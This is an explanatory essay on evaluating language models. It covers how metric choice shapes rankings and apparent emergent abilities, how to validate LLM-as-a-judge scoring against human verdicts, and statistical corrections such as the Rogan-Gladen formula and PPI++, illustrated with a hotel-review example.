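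NIST's *New Report* (2026) applies a closely related method to 22 models on three benchmarks. The method gave narrower margins of error than simple averages when estimating accuracy on similar questions in general. It also showed differences that averages hid. Models scored about 83% on both questions about tables and questions about logical fallacies, but a model's answers to the same question varied more on the fallacies than on the tables, where it tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong.

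The method requires more assumptions than an average, and the most doubtful one for a mixed benchmark is that a single ability explains all the scores. How well a model labels reviews may be a poor guide to how well it writes jokes. If most items test knowledge, the estimated ability will mainly reflect knowledge. The program will then give joke items a low value of a, because scores on them don't track that ability, and they will have almost no influence on the result. This is another hidden weighting, and it is harder to notice than one caused by a difference in spread.

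Judge grades and similarity scores also need other formulas, such as one with a separate difficulty for reaching each grade. The method can't fix a bad metric. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into selecting items, scoring them and combining the scores. An item response model improves the last step, but if BLEURT gives a false restatement a high score, that score still counts as evidence of ability.

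### Publishing a profile

A designer can also publish the separate scores without a total, since a total can hide differences that matter to a buyer. In MEGA-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had overall scores within 0.1% of each other, but Chen and colleagues found that Claude was better at planning and mathematics, and GPT-4o at extracting information and at tasks that required knowledge.

Readers can still use a profile to settle some comparisons, because a model that is better on every score is better under any positive weights. When the scores conflict, as they do for X and Y, readers have to decide what matters to them. That is reasonable for a hotel with a particular use in mind, but less helpful for someone comparing 50 models. A profile also lets each developer advertise whichever score favors its own model, and some readers will average the columns themselves, which brings back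 the hidden weights.

### Can a metric create a sudden improvement?

The choice of metric can affect both how models rank and how their abilities appear to change with size. In 2022, researchers reported that language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing metrics had created many of these jumps.

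Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. Exact match requires all five to be right, so the model's expected accuracy is p⁵. A graded metric could instead count the wrong digits, which average 5 × (1 − p).

| Chance of getting each digit right | Accuracy | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
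| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each row has one fewer wrong digit than the row above, but most of the gain in accuracy comes in the last step. The weakest model would also usually score zero on a test with 100 sums, which makes the later rise look even more abrupt. Prompt-level accuracy on instructions with many constraints works the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply for the largest model. When they scored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test items, they found that even the small models were right more often than chance.

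They also examined published claims about BIG-bench and found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is limited evidence, because the figure would be unsurprising if most of the tasks used those two metrics. As a more direct test, they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the right answer, and the jumps they examined disappeared.

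In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that exact match is often what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. This is a good reason to report exact match, but it doesn't show that anything changed suddenly inside the model. Wei's stronger reply is that on some tasks, such as writing words in phonetic symbols, performance also jumped under graded metrics.

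*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their threshold, although the step from 20% to 90% looks like a jump.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that some jumps are real. The researchers trained more than 30 models and tracked training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The turning point remained when they measured the probability of the correct option or the Brier score instead. The Brier score had improved before that point, but they note that such an improvement doesn't always mean a model has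 become better at the task.

A follow-up study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), helps to explain why graded metrics don't always give smooth results. It measured how closely scores on individual multiple-choice questions tracked the computing power used in training. On a set of science questions, the raw probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options had a correlation that high for only 40%. Accuracy was worse still, and the Brier score didn't restore the correlation. These three weaker metrics also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change less predictably.

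Later work partly supports both sides. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when the same kind of model was trained repeatedly from different random starting points, the results formed two clusters, even under a continuous metric. By contrast, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project in which graded metrics made results on MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the computing power. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

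A combined score can misrepresent when progress happened. If it includes exact match on some tasks and graded metrics on others, steady improvement may raise the graded scores for a year before the exact-match scores change. A designer who sees a sudden change in the total should rescore the same responses with a graded metric before concluding that the model has gained a new ability.

### When is one number still useful?

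A combined score is useful for decisions that have to be made repeatedly. A developer who tests a new version of a model every night needs a quick warning if it gets worse, and keeping the tasks, weights and references fixed makes the scores comparable. Developers can also use a combined score to cut a list of 50 models to five for closer study. Combining scores is safest when the tasks rank the models in mostly the same order, because then the weights hardly affect the overall ranking.

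Along with the total, a benchmark should publish the separate scores, the weights, the floor and ceiling for each metric, and, if it uses ranks, the list of models. It should also give a margin of error. With 100 independent reviews for each model, uncertainty in accuracy alone would give the difference between X's and Y's averages a margin of about 0.06, so X's lead of 0.01 is almost no evidence that X is better.

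It helps to report how far the weights would have to move to change the winner, because readers learn more from that than from the two averages. On the original scores, X leads only if accuracy has more than 44% of the weight. Equal weights give it 50%, which is barely above that threshold.

The hotel can avoid arbitrary weights if it can express both tasks in the same unit, such as staff time. Suppose employees spend two minutes correcting each wrong label and three minutes rewriting each bad restatement. In every 100 reviews, X gets 20 labels wrong and Y gets 30. If employees also have to rewrite 30 of X's restatements but only 15 of Y's, corrections take 130 minutes for X and 105 for Y. The hotel can't get the two rewriting figures from the similarity scores, but it could have its staff use both models for a week and count how many restatements they rewrite.

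## How can designers test a metric and correct for its errors?

If the hotel's staff count how many restatements they rewrite, they learn how good each model is and whether the similarity scores reflected this. Benchmark designers can test any metric similarly. They define success, collect human verdicts for each type of task, measure how far people agree, compare the metric's scores with the human verdicts, and test the metric on answers with deliberate faults. They then keep the metric and its version unchanged so that later scores stay comparable. If the metric's error rate is known, a formula can remove much of the resulting bias.

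### Collecting human verdicts

Designers have to define success before they grade any answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, lists defining the phenomenon as its first recommendation. For the restatements, the hotel might decide that an answer passes if it includes every complaint and adds nothing false. An answer could then leave out the praise for the staff and still pass. A designer who first notices such an omission after grading will be tempted to judge it in whichever way makes the metric look more accurate.

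People then grade a random sample of real responses without seeing the metric's scores. The sample should include every kind of model under test, and each type of task needs its own sample, because a judge model that grades sentiment labels perfectly may judge jokes poorly. If the metric agrees with people on 80% of 50 answers, the margin of error is about 11 points, and with 200 answers it falls to 5.5. CIF-Bench's human check had only about 38 questions for each of its four types.

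The graders should be free to overrule the reference answer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that was confident and right looked overconfident. When the researchers excluded tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent scored better on measures of how well it could predict its own success.

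At least two people should grade each answer independently. If they often disagree, the designer can read the disputed answers, clarify the rule and have people grade a fresh sample. The rate of human agreement also helps in interpreting the metric's results, though a metric can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each independently misjudge 10% of answers. They will agree on 82%, while a perfect metric would agree with each of them on 90%. A metric that agrees with people only as often as they agree with each other is therefore about as error-prone as one person.

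### Comparing the metric with people

The simplest comparison is the share of answers on which the metric and the human graders agree, but this depends heavily on how many of the answers are good. An example is a judge that passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, compared with a program that passes everything.

| Share of answers that are good | Judge's agreement with people | Agreement if everything passes |
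|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.5% | 90% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% | 20% |

On the sample with 90% good answers, the judge looks excellent but is barely ahead of a program that reads nothing. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed

J is 0.65 for the judge and 0 for the program in every row. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J) / 2, so it contains the same information, but J is more convenient for correcting scores.

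A designer should publish the two shares as well as J, and needs enough bad answers to measure how often the judge rejects them. A random sample of 100 answers might contain only ten bad ones. If the judge rejects seven of those, its true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The safest solution is to grade more answers. Adding bad answers from a much weaker model takes less work, but that model's mistakes may be easier to spot. Choosing only disputed cases, as RubricEval does for its hard set, would make the judge look worse than it is on ordinary answers.

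### Ranking models and grading answers

Item-level agreement is agreement on single answers, and system-level agreement is agreement about which models are better. A metric can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a metric that gives the right verdict on 70% of good restatements and 70% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them, misjudges many single answers but can still rank the models correctly given enough answers.

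| Model | Restatements that are good | Restatements that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% |
| B | 60% | 54% |
| C | 40% | 46% |

The metric ranks all three models correctly, although it is wrong about three in ten restatements. Its mistakes average out over many answers, but they shrink the gap between A and B from 20 points to 8. The benchmark would need seven or eight times as many reviews to detect that gap as reliably as human graders could.

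A metric that scores most answers correctly can still rank models in the wrong order if its mistakes fall mostly on one model. Suppose two models each restate 100 reviews, and one gets 80 right and the other 77. If the metric wrongly rejects six of the better model's correct answers and makes no other mistakes, it scores 97% of the 200 answers correctly but puts the better model behind, 74 to 77.

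Designers should test system-level agreement if the benchmark's users compare models, and item-level agreement if they act on single answers. System-level agreement is easy to overrate when there are few models, because a metric that ranks at random will put three models in the right order one time in six, and four models one time in 24.

### When graders reasonably disagree

All this assumes that each answer has one right verdict, which is often untrue of creative tasks. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items with several correct ratings. They find that how designers ask people for ratings, combine them and measure agreement can change which judge seems best, and therefore what people conclude about the models it grades.

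A hotel example shows how this can happen. Suppose people label 100 playful replies as friendly or rude. They all agree on 60. The other 40 could fairly be called either, but a majority picks "friendly" each time. One judge gets 10 of the clear replies wrong and calls all 40 divisive ones friendly. Another gets every clear reply right and calls 20 of the divisive ones rude.

| Rule for the 40 divisive replies | Judge with 10 clear mistakes | Judge with no clear mistakes |
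|---|---|---|
| Only the majority's verdict counts as right | 90% | 80% |
| Either verdict counts as right | 90% | 100% |

A designer who follows the majority rule will pick the judge that makes real mistakes. The designer can avoid this by letting graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to choose one. If the hotel wants to avoid offending anyone, it could instead ask, for example, whether a reasonable guest might find the reply rude. Then "rude" would be the right verdict on all 40 divisive replies, and both judges would need to be stricter.

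### Altering answers on purpose

A random sample may contain few examples of the mistakes that matter most. Designers can create more by taking answers that people have passed and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | What the metric should do |
|---|---|
| Reverse the meaning, for example from "the wifi failed" to "the wifi worked" | Fail the answer |
| Replace words with synonyms | Still pass it |
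| Add two sentences of harmless padding | Still pass it, unless the instruction set a length |
| Put a wrong sentiment label at the end of a fluent, confident explanation | Fail it |
| Put the right label in a clumsy sentence | Still pass it |

Comparing each altered answer with its original shows the effect of that change alone. These tests complement MEGA-Bench's dummy model, which can show only that a metric accepts reference answers. Even if a metric catches all 50 reversed answers in a small test, it could miss about 6% of such answers in general.

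Eigler and colleagues tested whether altered texts could replace human verdicts. They had language models damage reference answers at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases, so they ranked metrics by how closely their scores followed the damage levels. They used Spearman's correlation to compare this ranking with one based on human judgments.

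The two rankings agreed well for questions about Czech and Slovak regional knowledge, with correlations of up to 0.96. For summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model did the damage. For translations from English into Czech, it was never above 0.5. Some of the high figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers counted several settings of each metric as separate metrics. If every version of BLEU does badly in both rankings, that raises the correlation without showing that the method can tell two good metrics apart.

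Without human verdicts, a designer can't tell whether a new task will behave like the regional questions or like the summaries. Damaged answers are therefore good for finding a metric's weaknesses but risky for choosing between metrics. They are most useful in languages where human graders are scarce, if the model that damages the answers is fluent in the language and a small human sample supports the results.

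### Fixing the metric and its version

Testing usually leads a designer to change the metric, for example by rewording the judge's prompt. If the designer keeps rewording the prompt until the judge agrees with the human verdicts, the final agreement will be higher than it would be on new answers, because the prompt now fits those particular answers. The designer can avoid this by adjusting the prompt on one set of verdicts and reporting agreement on another.

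The designer should then freeze everything that affects the score: the judge model and its version, the prompt, the settings, the program that extracts answers, and any cut-off. NAAIMES, the international measurement network, recommends numbered versions such as 1.0.0, where the first number changes when the design does, the second for smaller adjustments and the third for bug fixes. It also advises evaluators to keep logs of the judge's outputs, which others can use to trace an odd score to a particular verdict.

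If the judge is replaced, the designer can test the new one against the same human verdicts. But those verdicts go out of date as the tested models improve. IF-RewardBench found that judges were less reliable on responses from stronger models, so a designer should add human verdicts on responses from new models from time to time.

### Correcting for known errors

Even a frozen metric makes mistakes, and grading more answers doesn't remove the bias they cause. Let θ be the share of answers that are really good, a the share of good answers that the judge passes, and b the share of bad answers that it passes. The judge's overall pass rate p has two parts, the good answers it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

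p = a × θ + b × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

The denominator, a − b, is Youden's J. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, an observed pass rate of 82% implies a true rate of (0.82 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 80%, and an observed rate of 43% implies (0.43 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 20%. A 60-point difference between two models therefore appears as 39 points in the raw scores. This judge overstates true pass rates below about 86% and understates those above it.

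The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and add a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for two sources of chance: which answers the judge graded, and which answers people graded to estimate a and b. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

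variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + θ² × a(1 − a)/(good answers checked) + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/(bad answers checked) ] / J²

Here n is the number of answers the judge graded. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from each model, and people have checked its verdicts on 100 good answers and 100 bad ones.

| Raw pass rate, with its usual margin | Corrected rate, with its full margin |
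|---|---|
| 82% ± 2.4 points | 80% ± 7 points |
| 43% ± 3.1 points | 20% ± 12 points |

The interval around the raw 43% is narrow but far from the true value of 20%. The corrected interval is wider for the weaker model because most of its answers are bad, so an error in b has a large effect. Lee and colleagues suggest first checking a small pilot sample, perhaps ten good answers and ten bad ones, then using the results to decide how many more of each to check. If people checked 170 bad answers and 30 good ones, the margin for the weaker model would fall from 12 points to 10.

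Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a judge that passed 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Intervals based on raw pass rates almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested, though the average interval was 18 to 27 points wide.

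### Is the judge worth using at all?

A designer with 200 human verdicts could also ignore the judge and score the model directly from those verdicts. For a model with a true rate of 80%, 200 randomly chosen answers give a margin of 5.5 points, narrower than the corrected judge's 7 points. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches when the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. Their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before it can beat human grading alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

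A corrected judge is more useful when there are many models. To grade 200 answers from each of 20 models, people would have to grade 4,000 answers, while a single estimate of a and b might serve for all 20 models, but only if the judge has the same error rates for each one.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human verdicts and the judge's verdicts together. People grade a random sample of the tested model's answers, and the judge grades the same sample and many more. The estimate starts with the human result and adjusts it:

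estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 78% of 200 answers. The judge passes 80% of the same answers and 82% of several thousand others, which suggests that the 200 answers were slightly worse than usual. The original method sets λ to 1, so the estimate is 78% + 2% = 80%. A refinement called PPI++ uses the λ that makes the interval narrowest. Here that is about 0.7, so the estimate is 78% + 0.7 × 2% = 79.4%.

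The table compares the margins for a model with a true rate of 80%. In each case, people grade 200 random answers. If there is also a judge, it grades so many other answers that their number no longer affects the margin.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 5.5 points |
| Correction formula | 6.0 points |
| PPI++ | 4.1 points |

PPI++ gives about the same precision as 370 human verdicts alone. It is also safer than the correction formula when the judge is poor. As J approaches zero, the correction formula divides by a tiny number, so its interval becomes extremely wide. In PPI++, λ also approaches zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human verdicts.

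However, PPI++ needs human verdicts on each tested model's own answers. If a designer reused verdicts on the 80% model's answers to score the 20% model, with λ set to 1, the estimate would be 80% + (43% − 82%) = 41%, about twice the true rate. The correction formula would still give 20%, because it doesn't depend on how many of the checked answers were good. Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference can share verdicts between models only if λ equals 1/J, which turns it into the correction formula.

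### When error rates differ between models

The correction formula can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models each write good restatements 60% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of the good ones from both. It passes 30% of the first model's bad restatements but 50% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more smoothly. The raw pass rates are 69% and 77%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 60% and 72%, which widens the false gap from 8 points to 12.

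Fiedler found a more extreme case with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the right answers are known. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
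| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction more than doubled the error with Mistral Large as judge and increased it by about 60% with Gemma 4 31B, yet it made the winner look certain. Using separate error rates removed this false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it greatly overstated the lead.

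The judges' J values would have been a warning. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share error rates.

A shared correction can be wrong even when the models pass that check. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than the other model. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated a difference within one point of zero, and its intervals included the true value.

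Fiedler's biology and mathematics examples show that a designer needs some human verdicts on every model before trusting a shared correction, which reduces the amount of human grading it saves. Fiedler chose the two subjects to contrast a bad case with a better one, so they can't be used to estimate how often the correction fails. If J is low for any model, a better judge or more human grading will help more than a different formula. Choosing a formula because it gives the most pleasing result would undermine the correction.

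### What official guidance asks for

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The draft covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. According to the Princeton comment, it also asks evaluators to qualify their claims and consider publishing results for single items as well as averages. Item results let outsiders check how a metric scored each response. As of December 5, 2026, a final version doesn't appear in NIST's recent AI news.

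NAAIMES's July 2026 guidance complements the NIST draft and is more specific about judges. NAAIMES asks evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and to use the same criteria and graders for every model. It also suggests using several judges or sets of criteria, measuring how much they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference. Anthropic advises evaluators to report how well their graders agree with human experts, and to consider using a grading model other than the ones being tested.

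Fiedler's biology results show that using the same grader for every model, though sensible, doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The NAAIMES guidance sets no minimum level of agreement, which is reasonable because the right level depends on the decision. If the hotel wants to detect a 5-point difference between two models, a corrected score with a 7-point margin is too imprecise, however well the judge agrees with people.
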